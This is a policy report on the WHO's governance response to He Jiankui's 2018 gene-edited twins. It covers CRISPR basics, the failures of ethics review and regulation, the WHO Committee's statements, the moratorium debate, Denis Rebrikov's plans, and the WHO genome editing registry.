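# The WHO response to gene-edited babies and what it suggests for governing AI biological design

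## Genome editing and the edited babies of 2018

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos. The World Health Organization (WHO) responded with an expert committee, a public registry of trials and, in 2021, a governance framework with recommendations in nine areas. This raises the questions of how much of that response WHO and its member states had built and used by the end of 2026, and which parts of it could serve to govern AI tools that design proteins, genomes and other biological material.

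### How editing works

Human genome editing means changing the DNA of human cells at chosen places. Older genetic engineering inserted new DNA more or less at random, whereas an editing tool finds a particular sequence among the roughly three billion letters of the genome and cuts there. He Jiankui used CRISPR, the tool most laboratories use, which scientists adapted from a bacterial defence against viruses.

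CRISPR uses a short guide made of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, to find and pair with a matching sequence in the DNA. A protein called Cas9 travels with the guide and cuts both strands of the DNA at that spot. The cell then repairs the break, often imperfectly, gaining or losing a few DNA letters, which is usually enough to disable a gene. If the researcher also supplies a DNA template, the cell may copy it, allowing the researcher to correct or add a sequence. The law professor Marchant (2021), in *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing*, attributes the tool's rapid spread to the guide. Earlier editors needed a newly designed protein for every target, and making a new piece of RNA takes far less skill.

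Cas9 can cut DNA in the wrong place. The guide can settle on a stretch of DNA that closely resembles the target, and Cas9 then makes an off-target change, perhaps in a gene that the person needs. Even a cut in the right place can cause errors, and Wiley, Cheek and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology*, mention the loss of whole chromosomes as one possibility. Editing an embryo can also cause mosaicism, in which some cells have one edit, some have another and some have none, because the embryo may keep dividing while the editor works.

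Mosaicism also undermines testing. A clinic can take a few cells from an early embryo and read their DNA, but the remaining cells may carry different changes. MIT Technology Review showed He Jiankui's unpublished paper to Fyodor Urnov, a genome-editing scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Urnov said in the magazine's *China's CRISPR babies* (2019) that ruling out off-target changes in an embryo would require inspecting every cell, which would destroy the embryo.

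### Somatic, germline and heritable editing

The rules depend on which cells a researcher edits and what happens to them afterwards. Somatic editing changes a patient's body cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. For blood diseases, doctors can take cells out, edit them, check the result and put them back. For most other organs, they have to send the editor into the body, and they cannot retrieve it if it makes a wrong edit. Regulators treat somatic editing much like other gene therapies. In December 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025, *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*).

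Germline editing is the laboratory editing of embryos, eggs, sperm or the cells that give rise to them, with no pregnancy intended. Heritable editing uses the edited embryo, egg or sperm to start a pregnancy. The laboratory work may be identical up to that step. The resulting child carries the edit in every cell, unless the embryo was mosaic, and can pass it on. WHO's committee adopted these two terms in 2021. Most earlier writers, and the official statements of 2015 to 2018, used "germline editing" for both.

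Scientists had already disagreed over editing human embryos in the laboratory. In 2015 a team under Huang Junjiu at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou became the first to do it. They edited a gene responsible for a blood disorder, using embryos that hospitals had discarded as unviable. Most Western scientists viewed the work negatively, according to Zou and colleagues. Qiu Renzong, a leading Chinese bioethicist, defended it as basic research but said heritable editing should stay forbidden.

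The medical need for heritable editing is small. Couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can usually use in vitro fertilisation (IVF), test the embryos and transfer a healthy one, so Marchant estimates that very few would need an edit to have a healthy child who is genetically their own. Objections include that errors would affect every cell and perhaps several generations, that people who do not yet exist cannot consent, and that wealthy parents might buy traits for their children. Marchant does not find the consent argument decisive, because parents regularly make decisions that affect their future children's health. Specialists have never agreed that the practice is wrong in principle. Wiley and colleagues read 223 publications from 2014 to 2023 and judged that 76 endorsed editing embryos in at least some circumstances, 30 rejected it and 117 did neither.

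### The rules before November 2018

No country had approved heritable editing by 2018, but the legal obstacles varied widely. The only binding international rule was Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty, which allows changes to a person's genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease and prohibits any that aim to alter the DNA of later generations. In 2021, Marchant counted 29 states that had ratified the treaty, six of them with reservations, and found no interest in it outside Europe. In the United States, a clause that Congress has to renew every year in its spending law stopped the FDA from considering any application for a trial. In Britain, nobody could create a human embryo for any purpose without a licence from the standing regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority.

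Elsewhere the norm rested largely on scientists' declarations. In December 2015 the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held an international summit in Washington. Its organising committee concluded that it "would be irresponsible to proceed" with clinical use until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate. In *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?*, Greely (2019) argues that such a statement already amounted to a moratorium that would last until the conditions were met.

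In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, with members from several countries, again advised against heritable genome editing for the time being, but said it might become acceptable if ten criteria were met. One criterion limited it to restoring the normal form of a gene in children who would otherwise have a serious single-gene disease. The German Ethics Council noticed the change of tone, which *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* describes as a shift from forbidding the practice while the risks were unknown to allowing it once scientists had measured them accurately. The change in wording is slight, but it matters a good deal to a scientist who believes he has measured the risks.

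The committee wrote principles and expected each country to turn them into regulation. Jeffrey Kahn, a bioethicist who served on it, explained in the Carnegie Council's *Gene Editing Governance & Dr. He Jiankui, with Jeffrey Kahn* (2019) that no mechanism exists for issuing international directives. The principles did not become regulation in the 21 months before the births became public, partly for lack of time, he said.

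In 2003, China's science and health ministries issued guidelines on embryonic stem cell research that prohibited work on embryos more than 14 days old and the implantation of a genetically modified embryo in a uterus. Zou and colleagues observe that the punishment for breaking such rules often went no further than a warning or a notice of criticism, and that a breach of the 2003 guidelines carried no specific charge or sentence. Ethics committees inside hospitals and research institutes were responsible for checking projects in advance, but their members often held several other posts and had no relevant training. The national expert committee on medical ethics gave only policy advice.

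This explains why people contradicted one another in late 2018 about whether the experiment was illegal. Official accounts said it was explicitly banned. The South China Morning Post's *'We're in the dark'* reported that a government researcher in medical ethics, who asked not to be named, said no law or regulation forbade the creation of edited children and any hospital could approve such an experiment. The guidelines did forbid it, but the researcher was close to right because they had little force.

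### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui was an entrepreneur and an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports that he owned six companies and held large stakes in seven, and that two of the firms in which he had shares worked in genetic testing. Other specialists knew that he edited human embryos in the laboratory and heard him talk about it at small meetings.

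He Jiankui targeted CCR5, the gene for a surface protein that most strains of HIV need to enter the immune system's T cells. Some people naturally have a version of the gene that lacks 32 DNA letters and yields no working protein. About one in ten people of European descent carry one copy of this version, which slows the disease, and people who inherit it from both parents strongly resist infection. He Jiankui proposed to disable CCR5 in embryos to produce children with the same resistance. Even complete success would not have protected them against strains that use a different protein, CXCR4. *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* notes that doctors have increasingly reported infections with these strains in people who have two altered copies.

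Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019) reported the findings of the provincial investigators. He Jiankui assembled a team in June 2016 that included members from abroad. From March 2017, the month after the US academies published their ten criteria, he recruited eight couples through a volunteer group for people affected by HIV. In each couple, the man had the virus and the woman did not.

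The couples had reasons to join the trial that had little to do with gene editing. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, but the trial offered them IVF. The team evaded the rules by having healthy people take the blood tests in the volunteers' place. It also offered to pay for the IVF, supportive care and a daily allowance, a package that *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* puts at $40,000.

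He Jiankui defended the consent process in Caixin Global's *Scientist Defends His Human Gene-Editing Experiment, Says More to Come* (2018), saying he had taken the volunteers through the form "line by line, paragraph by paragraph" and then left each couple time to talk in private. Chen and colleagues examined the documents and reached a much less favourable view. The form described the project as AIDS vaccine research. It mentioned that the editor might miss its target but did not explain what that could mean for a child. The couples also seem not to have learned that other safe methods already prevent a father from passing on HIV, or that the man recruiting them had a financial interest in genetics companies. The critics have a much stronger case on consent, because going through a misleading form carefully does not correct it.

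Provincial investigators concluded that the trial's ethics certificate was a fake. The trial's paperwork named Shenzhen HarMoniCare Women and Children's Hospital as the approving body. The hospital's owner said that somebody had probably forged the signatures and that the hospital's ethics committee had held no meeting on the trial, according to the Oman Observer's *Scientists, officials in China abhor gene editing that geneticist claims*. A former medical director named on the form denied signing it. An official of the ethics committee in the university's biology department told the South China Morning Post that He Jiankui had earlier approached the committee, which could approve only animal trials and told him to find a hospital. This account seems to conflict with the university's statement that it knew nothing of the research.

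The team added one step to ordinary IVF, injecting the CRISPR components into the eggs along with the sperm. Before that, they washed the father's sperm to remove the fluid that can carry HIV, which was enough to protect the children from infection at conception. Later they removed a few cells from each embryo and read the DNA. Both copies of CCR5 had changed in one of the embryos that became the twins, but only one copy had changed in the other. According to BioCentury's *Jiankui He defends CCR5 gene editing in embryos* (2018), He Jiankui told the Hong Kong summit that the parents still wanted both embryos transferred.

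One couple withdrew during the trial and five did not conceive. Two women became pregnant. The first gave birth in October 2018 to the girls known as Lulu and Nana, and the second had a baby some months later.

### The announcement in Hong Kong

He Jiankui had planned a more orderly announcement of the births. He submitted a paper to *Nature* in mid-November, gave the Associated Press access to his laboratory, and was due to speak at the second international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. On 25 November a reporter found the record of his trial in a public registry and published the story, and within hours he posted a series of videos on YouTube. MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) describes these events. The next morning his university disowned the work, and *Nature* cancelled its review. Chinese state media had at first hailed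 the births as a national success, but the *People's Daily* deleted its item when condemnation came from abroad. More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a statement denouncing the trial.

On 28 November He Jiankui appeared at the summit before hundreds of journalists, apologised that the results had leaked, and presented his data. Kahn, who was in the hall, remembers the audience photographing every slide because they believed they would never see the data again. Two members of the organising committee then questioned He on stage, and under pressure he admitted a second pregnancy. David Baltimore, the biologist who chaired the committee, told the meeting that the scientific community had failed to regulate itself.

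The summit's closing statement held that the risks were still too great for clinical trials, but it recommended a "translational pathway" towards them, meaning an agreed series of steps from laboratory to clinic. Greely thinks the case for heritable editing is strong for a few uses, but he was dismayed that the committee had dropped the "broad societal consensus" of 2015 from its conditions just when the public had most reason to doubt that scientists would ask its permission.

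### The medical objections

Doctors first objected that the children had nothing wrong with them. HIV is an infection, not an inherited disease, and sperm washing had already dealt with the risk from the father. The edit could help only if one of the girls was exposed to the virus later in life, and there are simpler ways to prevent infection. He Jiankui maintained that he had followed the 2017 report, but his trial failed the report's criterion on serious single-gene disease from the start.

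He Jiankui also failed to give either girl the natural 32-letter deletion in CCR5 that he was aiming for. Each had new mutations in the gene that nobody had seen in a human before, and he expected them to work the same way without having checked. Urnov pointed out that the team could have made identical edits in immune cells in a dish, exposed them to HIV and seen which survived, while the embryos stayed frozen. The twin with one unedited copy of the gene could have partial resistance to HIV at best.

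The team reported a single off-target change in the embryos, but it could search only the few cells it had removed. Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing specialist at the University of Pennsylvania who saw the paper before the announcement, found plain evidence of mosaicism in the sequencing data, which the manuscript did not interpret. Some of the girls' cells may carry the CCR5 edits and others may not, and some may carry errors that nobody has looked for. Disabling CCR5 can also make people more vulnerable to other infections, as the British biologist Robin Lovell-Badge reminded He Jiankui in an exchange that Xconomy's *Under Fire, He Jiankui Says He’s “Proud” to Help Make CRISPR’d Babies* describes.

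Nearly all of this evidence comes from He Jiankui's own slides and drafts, and outside scientists have had no blood sample to test. Greely said a year later that there was almost no independent evidence for anything in the paper, though he believed the babies existed and their DNA had probably been edited. A Chinese court later accepted that three edited children had been born.

### The sentence

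In January 2019 the provincial investigators announced that He Jiankui had evaded supervision in pursuit of fame and gain, and his university ended his contract. The authorities promised medical follow-up for the children, according to the National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019). On 30 December 2019 a district court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues from medical institutes in Guangdong were also sentenced, Zhang Renli to two years and Qin Jinzhou to a suspended term of 18 months. All three pleaded guilty, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). He Jiankui also received a lifetime ban from reproductive medicine.

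The three defendants were convicted of illegal medical practice, which covers treating patients without a licence. None was a qualified doctor. The court strongly condemned the editing, but the charge was based on the missing licence, and it is unclear what a licensed fertility doctor would have faced for the same act. China's legislature closed that gap in December 2020 by making illegal embryo editing and cloning a specific crime. In Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research*, Wei Wensheng, a gene-editing researcher at Peking University, called the court's punishments "definitely a deterrent" within China.

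### Where the controls failed

Most of the controls that ought to have stopped the experiment existed in some form. The funding is the least clear part of the case. The investigators found that He Jiankui had raised the money himself, yet his slides, consent forms and registry entry listed the science ministry, a Shenzhen city commission and his university as sources. The ministry denied funding the work. Quartz's *China might have funded the Crispr baby experiment it distanced itself from* raises the possibility that he used grants he had won earlier for something else, in which case the funders paid for the experiment without knowing it.

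| Control | What it should have done | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | Judge the plan before any couple joined | The team used a forged certificate. The university's committee could rule only on animal work and sent him elsewhere. |
| Hospital | Screen the patients and refuse to transfer edited embryos | Stand-ins took the blood tests. An IVF specialist told MIT Technology Review that the treating doctors may not have known of the HIV or the editing. |
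| Funders | Know what their money paid for | His documents named public funders. The ministry denied any part, and Quartz found it unclear whether the institutions knew. |
| National rules | Forbid the act and punish it | The 2003 guidelines forbade it and set no penalty. The court had to use a law on unlicensed medicine. |
| Scientific peers | Dissuade him or raise the alarm | Several foreign scientists who knew or suspected advised him against it, and none alerted anyone before the births. |

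### What WHO can do

WHO advises governments, convenes experts and officials, and publishes standards that health ministries and others may adopt. It does not license clinics or run laboratories' ethics committees. Its member states can negotiate binding treaties through it, as they did on tobacco in 2003, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, and WHO cannot force them to comply. Scientific American's *CRISPR-Edited Babies Arrived, and Regulators Are Still Racing to Catch Up* reported in 2019 that WHO would make recommendations on genome editing, and each country would decide whether to adopt them and how to enforce them. Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the FDA who co-chaired WHO's committee, explained her difficulty with a global moratorium by asking, "Who has the authority to put a moratorium in place?" She also did not know who would enforce it or decide when to lift it.

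Guidance, principles, codes of conduct and professional standards of this sort are called soft law, which governments cannot directly enforce. Marchant describes a general shift towards soft law in governing new technology, because treaties take years to negotiate and states often comply with them poorly. Others can put pressure on people to follow soft law: journals can refuse papers, funders can refuse grants, and colleagues can refuse to work with someone. In a small example from the He Jiankui case, *Nature* required authors to register clinical trials before submitting a paper, and the registry entry he made to comply exposed his work. The requirement, which no government had imposed, had this effect only after the twins had been born.

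It is debatable whether countries need a common rule. Marchant sets out the case against one, which is that nations hold different values about embryos, negotiation uses money that poorer states might better spend on their own regulators, and countries with different systems can learn from each other. The case for a common rule is that clinics selling unproven stem cell treatments have already drawn patients to countries with looser oversight, and a government that wants the income has a reason to keep its rules weak. Some also hold that the human gene pool is the common property of humankind, which would mean that no single nation should decide to alter it.

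The stem cell trade is also the best guide to where soft law would be weakest. In 2019, Alta Charo, a bioethicist on WHO's committee, expected little trouble from countries with sophisticated regulators or from those too poor to support the research. She worried more about the countries in between, which had capable clinics but often enforced rules laxly. She thought WHO might be able to encourage governments there to police their clinics.

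## The WHO committee and its first statements, December 2018 to July 2019

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's Director-General, promised an expert panel on gene editing at a press conference on 3 December 2018, eight days after the story of the twins broke. "This is uncharted water", he told reporters, according to CNN's *WHO panel to address complex issues around gene editing* (2018). WHO formally announced the panel on 14 December, before asking anyone to join, and named the members in February 2019. The panel's job, according to its official title, was to develop global standards for the field. This report calls it the Committee.

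### Members, money and mandate

The Committee's 18 members came from all six WHO regions. Margaret Hamburg and Edwin Cameron, a South African judge, co-chaired it. WHO's *Human Genome Editing* (2021), which contains the Committee's final recommendations, lists the members. They included laboratory scientists such as Robin Lovell-Badge, the bioethicists Alta Charo and Françoise Baylis, an official of the Saudi drug regulator and a member of an infertility counsellors' association. Three members were American and one, Zhai Xiaomei of Peking Union Medical College, was Chinese. None was Russian, although the Committee's first test would come from Russia.

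WHO acknowledges only one funder, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research. A grant of this kind suits a project with an end date, but it does not pay for carrying out the project's recommendations. The Committee later warned WHO against "unfunded mandates".

The Committee was set up to advise the Director-General on how institutions, countries, regions and the world should govern genome editing. The Director-General could accept or ignore the advice. The Committee had no power to investigate anyone, and when reporters asked about He Jiankui in March 2019, officials replied that it was there to build a broader framework. The Committee chose to cover somatic as well as germline editing. Lovell-Badge (2019) gives the reasons in *Human Genome Editing*, his slides on the Committee's work: somatic trials had already begun, they could affect many more patients, and rogue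 clinics might exploit gaps in national rules.

The WHO committee's mandate did not cover safety and efficacy. Those questions went to the International Commission on the Clinical Use of Human Germline Genome Editing, which the US National Academies and Britain's Royal Society led with the support of dozens of other science academies. The Commission was to define criteria for judging whether a trial of heritable editing should be allowed. The academies promised in the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019) to liaise closely with WHO.

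Because of the division, the Committee did not have to debate how many off-target changes or how much mosaicism a regulator could tolerate in an embryo, which would probably have taken months. By the autumn of 2019 it had working groups on a registry, reporting misconduct, national oversight and public education. Their subjects included what Lovell-Badge's slides call "risk havens", countries where a researcher might set up purely to escape stricter rules at home. A panel of geneticists was not especially qualified to deal with these problems.

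Regulators now had to look to two bodies for guidance, which made their work harder. An official reviewing an application for heritable editing has to decide whether the method is safe enough and whether the country wants it at all. The Committee would tell regulators that it was too early to proceed. The academies, which had organised the Hong Kong summit and are not accountable to voters, would write the criteria for deciding when the time had come. They acknowledged the need for "broad societal consensus", but neither body had the job of establishing whether it existed.

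### The finding of March 2019

The Committee first met in Geneva on 18 and 19 March 2019, behind closed doors and with only Cameron absent. It agreed that it was "irresponsible at this time for anyone to proceed" with clinical germline editing, which WHO now calls heritable editing. The wording was close to that of the 2015 summit, but the summit's organisers had set conditions, safety and broad societal consensus, whereas the Committee did not say what would have to change before anyone could proceed.

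The members also asked WHO to start work immediately on a central registry of human genome editing research. Hamburg wanted journals and funders to require registration, but WHYY's *UN*, an Associated Press report, says the experts had not worked out how to reprimand a scientist who refused.

The Committee also invited everyone doing human genome editing research to talk to it, a request that received less attention. Lovell-Badge's slides extend the invitation to anyone "aware of" relevant work. People in the position of the foreign scientists who had kept quiet about He Jiankui could now take their suspicions to the Committee, though it could not yet promise them confidentiality or protection.

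### The dispute over a moratorium

Five days before that meeting, on 13 March, *Nature* published *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, by the geneticist Eric Lander and colleagues. They included Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, two of the main inventors of CRISPR editing, and Baylis, who sat on the Committee. They called for a temporary worldwide halt to transferring edited embryos and to using edited eggs or sperm to create a child. Laboratory research and somatic treatment would continue, according to The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*. The halt would last five years while countries worked out an international framework, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH, scientists push for moratorium on using CRISPR to make 'designer babies'*.

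Lander's group held that earlier warnings had been too unclear and too mild, and that the births in China proved it. They also wanted an international body to oversee use of the technology (Los Angeles Times, 2019). Rosemann, Balen and colleagues (2019), in *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context*, summarise the group's view as being that whole societies, not scientists or doctors, should decide whether to move towards clinical use. Francis Collins, director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, backed an immediate moratorium and was still calling for one in November.

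The events of 2018 only partly support the complaint about wording. He Jiankui claimed to have followed the US academies' 2017 report, and a flat prohibition would have denied him that defence. But the Chinese guidelines of 2003 were already a flat prohibition, and his team went ahead with a forged certificate.

The heads of the US academies and the Royal Society replied to Lander's group on the day the article appeared. They shared its concerns and pointed out that the summits of 2015 and 2018 had both called clinical use irresponsible. They did not endorse a moratorium and offered the work of their Commission instead. Their reply did not really answer Lander's group, which had complained that those summit statements had failed. Jennifer Doudna, another pioneer of CRISPR, did not sign the article either and preferred the academies' plan to develop standards, according to Stem Cell Network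 NRW's *Call for Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing Published* (2019).

Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, make a fuller case against a moratorium. They argue that a moratorium is by definition temporary, so its supporters have to choose either a fixed term or an event that will end it, and justify the choice. Sovereign states can decline to join, and researchers can move to the ones that do. Researchers who stay may face extra paperwork and public suspicion for legitimate work, because few people outside the field distinguish between editing an embryo in a dish and editing one for a pregnancy. Kaan and colleagues would rather have scientists build a consensus that changes with the evidence, and have journals, funders, universities and fertility clinics enforce it.

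The first objection does not apply to the proposal from Lander's group, which called for a moratorium with a fixed term. National sovereignty and the movement of researchers to other countries limit every instrument available to WHO, including the framework the Committee later wrote, so they are no more a reason to reject a moratorium than to reject the alternatives. The worry that suspicion would spread to legitimate research is harder to dismiss, even though the proposal expressly exempted that research.

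On the day the Committee announced its finding, Hamburg explained why it had not called for a moratorium. According to Cohen (2019), in *WHO panel proposes new global registry for all CRISPR human experiments*, she told reporters that a "vague moratorium" was not the answer. She said the Committee had a "broader charge" and would spend the next 18 months on global standards. BioNews' *WHO calls for global human genome editing research registry* reports her explanation that the Committee was not calling for a permanent moratorium, though Lander's group had not asked for a permanent one. The breadth of the mandate is the most convincing reason. A committee that also had to deal with somatic trials and rogue clinics could reasonably fear that the word "moratorium" would overshadow everything else it said.

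Vagueness is the least convincing, because the advice that WHO issued four months later had no term and no clear trigger.

### The Russian plan and the July statement

On 10 June 2019 *Nature* reported that Denis Rebrikov, a Russian molecular biologist, intended to become the second person to create edited children. Rebrikov was vice-rector for research at the Pirogov medical university in Moscow and worked at the Kulakov centre, a large state fertility clinic. Like He Jiankui, he wanted to disable CCR5, but in embryos from women with HIV who respond poorly to drugs and might infect the fetus during pregnancy. The edit would therefore address a real risk that washing sperm cannot remove. But such women are rare, and many scientists still thought the unknown risks of editing were too high.

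Rebrikov gave different impressions to different audiences. He said "We can't stop progress with words on paper" in *Russian geneticist answers challenges to his plan to make gene-edited babies* (Cohen, 2019). Scientific American's *Russian Biologist Plans More CRISPR-Edited Babies* describes him as tempted to proceed before Russia had settled its rules, but also as planning to seek approval from three government agencies to reduce the chance of punishment. He sounded far more cautious to Forbes Russia. In *HYIP in "Nature* (Aleksenko, 2019), he said that his team did not transfer edited embryos "because it is impossible", that he had not yet proved the method safe, and that the law would first have to provide for justified cases. In the same article, Ekaterina Pomerantseva, a geneticist at a Moscow company, suspected that he had made the announcement for publicity. Rebrikov replied that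 the journalists had come to him.

Two leading figures in science condemned the plan to create CRISPR babies in Russia but admitted that their organisations had no authority to stop it, according to Bio-IT World's *Officials Say They Lack Authority To Halt CRISPR Babies Plan In Russia* (2019).

On 26 July, 46 days after the *Nature* report, the Director-General accepted the Committee's March finding and made it WHO's own advice. WHO's *Statement on governance and oversight of human genome editing* (2019) does not mention Russia or Rebrikov, but Baylis (2019), in *A year after the first CRISPR babies*, presents it as a response to him, made on the Committee's advice. WHO advised regulators and ethics authorities to refuse approval for clinical applications of germline editing. Tedros went further in the accompanying quotation, saying that regulators everywhere "should not allow any further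 work in this area" until they had properly considered its implications. Read literally, that would cover laboratory research on embryos, which the Committee had not called irresponsible. The Committee repeated the narrower formal advice in 2021.

In effect, this was a request for a moratorium that didn't use the word. Molteni (2019), in *The World Health Organization Says No More Gene-edited Babies*, called it the most authoritative statement so far on the subject and noted that it stopped short of a full moratorium. Campaigners still wanted the word, and in 2021 the Center for Genetics and Society regretted its absence in *Comment on WHO Human Genome Editing Recommendations*. A new call for a moratorium followed in 2025.

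Rebrikov carried on, but he had failed to find suitable women with HIV, and by September he was concentrating on GJB2, a gene in which mutations cause hereditary deafness. When both partners carry two faulty copies, every embryo they conceive inherits the condition, so this is one of the few situations in which embryo testing cannot replace editing. But hearing loss is not fatal, and many people with it use hearing aids or cochlear implants. Scientific American's *Russian “CRISPR Baby” Scientist Has Started Editing Genes in Human Eggs* quoted Doudna calling the project "recklessly opportunistic". One couple had agreed to begin, but the woman then paused to get a cochlear implant. Rebrikov was in discussion with four other couples.

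### Whether Russia heeded the call

In its 2021 recommendations, the Committee wrote that the July statement's call "was heeded" and gave Russia as its example. The Committee used this claim to support its first recommendation, that WHO and its Director-General should lead by moral persuasion.

In October 2019 the Russian health ministry declared that any clinical use of editing in human embryos and germ cells was premature. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, the ministry's reason was that the possible short-term and long-term complications had not been explored. The ministry also explicitly endorsed WHO's position, writing in a passage quoted by Baylis that it "should be decisive in the formation of country policies in this area". Governments rarely give non-binding advice so much weight. Brennan (2019) reported in *WHO Commends Russian Response to Proposed Heritable Human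 Genome Editing* that the Committee publicly praised the ministry on 8 November for setting a "reassuring example".

Russia had no statute on heritable editing. A 2012 ministry order listed the fertility treatments that licensed clinics could provide and did not mention editing, and the ministry now took this omission to mean that it could not approve the practice. *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, a comparative legal study of how countries stretch old fertility rules to cover new techniques, reports that commentators thought this reasoning could look flimsy. The interpretation did not make heritable editing unlawful, and the ministry acknowledged that Russia needed more comprehensive oversight. WHO's advice influenced how officials read the 2012 order, but the order itself did not change.

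Pressure also came from inside Russia. On 17 September Sergei Kutsev, the health ministry's chief specialist in medical genetics, announced that Russian geneticists were preparing a letter asking the minister to freeze genome editing experiments, according to TASS's *Russian geneticists to urge Health Ministry to freeze genome editing experiments* (2019). The ministry had also seen China's embarrassment less than a year before, so it could well have reached the same position without WHO. The available evidence is not enough to separate these causes.

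There was also no application to refuse yet, because Rebrikov had planned to apply in October and then postponed. He wrote to *Nature* on 17 October, "I will definitely not transfer an edited embryo without the permission of the regulator". He had been promising to seek permission since June, before WHO's statement, and he held to his plans for three months after it. Baylis, whose committee had advised the Director-General, describes him as "undeterred". The ministry's answer appears to have stopped him, but he expected approval to follow once his laboratory data showed the method was safe.

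"Heeded" is a fair description of what one ministry said, but it is too strong as a general claim because the Committee named no other country where a regulator had faced the question. The July statement also depended on the scientist coming forward, since WHO addressed it to regulators and ethics authorities, who can refuse only what somebody brings to them. Rebrikov talked to journalists and promised to apply, but He Jiankui hid his trial from the authorities, so they would have had no application to refuse even if the same advice had been in force in 2017.

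### How long the response took

The table counts from 25 November 2018, when the news of the twins broke.

| Date | Step | Time since the news |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2018 | The Director-General promised a panel | 8 days |
| 14 December 2018 | WHO announced the Committee | 19 days |
| February 2019 | WHO named the members | Two to three months |
| 19 March 2019 | The Committee issued its first finding | 114 days |
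| 10 June 2019 | *Nature* reported Rebrikov's plan | 197 days |
| 26 July 2019 | The Director-General advised regulators to refuse approvals | 243 days |
| 29 August 2019 | WHO launched the first phase of the registry | 277 days |
| October 2019 | The Russian health ministry called clinical use premature | Between 10 and 11 months |
| 12 July 2021 | WHO published the framework and recommendations | 960 days |

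WHO took 129 days to turn a one-sentence finding into advice to regulators, making this the slowest of the early steps even though it required the least work. Officials may have seen no urgency until a second scientist, Rebrikov, announced his plans, but the delay meant that no regulator had received WHO's advice when he did.

The final reports also came late. In March 2019 the Committee expected to finish in about 18 months, or around September 2020. In November 2019, after the turmoil over Russia, Hamburg and Cameron aimed to finish before the end of 2020 (*WHO sticks to 2020 governance plan for human-genome editing*, 2019). The reports appeared more than six months after that, with the COVID-19 pandemic in between. Rebrikov had complained in 2019 that he wanted to follow international rules but could not find any. Lovell-Badge answered that it was "ridiculous" to expect global solutions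 to such a complex matter within a few months.

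## The registry of genome editing trials: how it works and what it records

The registry was the first thing the Committee asked WHO to build, and WHO had a version running on 29 August 2019, a little over five months later. It is a search that WHO runs over records that scientists have already entered elsewhere. The name misleadingly suggests an office where scientists enter their genome editing trials and somebody checks the entries.

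### How a trial reaches the Registry

A company that wants to test gene-edited blood cells as a treatment in patients files a description of the trial with a national or regional registry, such as ClinicalTrials.gov in the United States or the Chinese Clinical Trial Registry. WHO's standard description has 24 items, including the treatment, the disease, the sponsor and the results the company intends to measure.

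The registry then sends the record to ICTRP, WHO's pooled database, which draws on ClinicalTrials.gov and 17 other registries. Namiot, Smirnovová and colleagues (2023), in *The international clinical trials registry platform (ICTRP)*, counted 689,793 trials in it from 1990 to 2020, compared with about 362,500 in ClinicalTrials.gov alone. Some trials appear more than once because a sponsor working in several countries may register in each. ICTRP links the duplicates it detects, and Namiot and colleagues had to find the rest by comparing titles, sponsors and drug names.

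In the last step, a filter selects the ICTRP records that contain certain words, and these records make up the Registry. According to WHO's question-and-answer document *Human Genome Editing Registry* (2020), the words include "genome editing", "gene editing", "CRISPR", several product names, and ZFN and TALEN, the abbreviations for two older families of editing tool. A working group of the Committee wrote the list. WHO says that no one can register a trial directly with the Registry.

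WHO admitted that such a filter would return irrelevant records and miss relevant ones, and asked users to report the gaps. Both errors are easy to find in ClinicalTrials.gov, which Li and Li (2026) searched with a similar list of words in *Individualized and Platform-Designated Gene-Editing Studies in the Registered Clinical Record*. One cancer treatment made from edited immune cells has two records there. One describes the cells as base-edited, meaning that single DNA letters were changed without cutting both strands. The other calls them only "genetically modified", so a search for editing words misses it. The same search also returned a study of gene-edited food and one of a malaria parasite altered with CRISPR, neither of which involves editing a human being.

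The Registry therefore contains only information that was already public, and it places no new duty on researchers. That was deliberate, since Lovell-Badge's slides describe a pilot that should not impose a regulatory burden. The Registry lets people look for trials in one place. *Inadequate reporting quality of registered genome editing trials*, an audit published in 2022, covers 81 genuine trials. Anyone who relied on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, would have missed 13 of them, or about one in six. Twelve of these were only in the Chinese registry and one was only in the European Union's.

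### Why researchers register

Scientific journals provide much of the pressure to register. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, began to refuse reports of trials that had not been registered. A researcher who wants to publish in a leading journal has to register the trial, even if national law doesn't require it.

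National law adds to this unevenly. Congress made registration compulsory for some American trials around 2000, when the NIH created ClinicalTrials.gov. But current American rules on registering trials and reporting results exempt phase 1 trials, the first small tests of a treatment in people. About half of the trials in the 2022 audit were at that stage. The Chinese registry requires researchers to register before they recruit the first participant.

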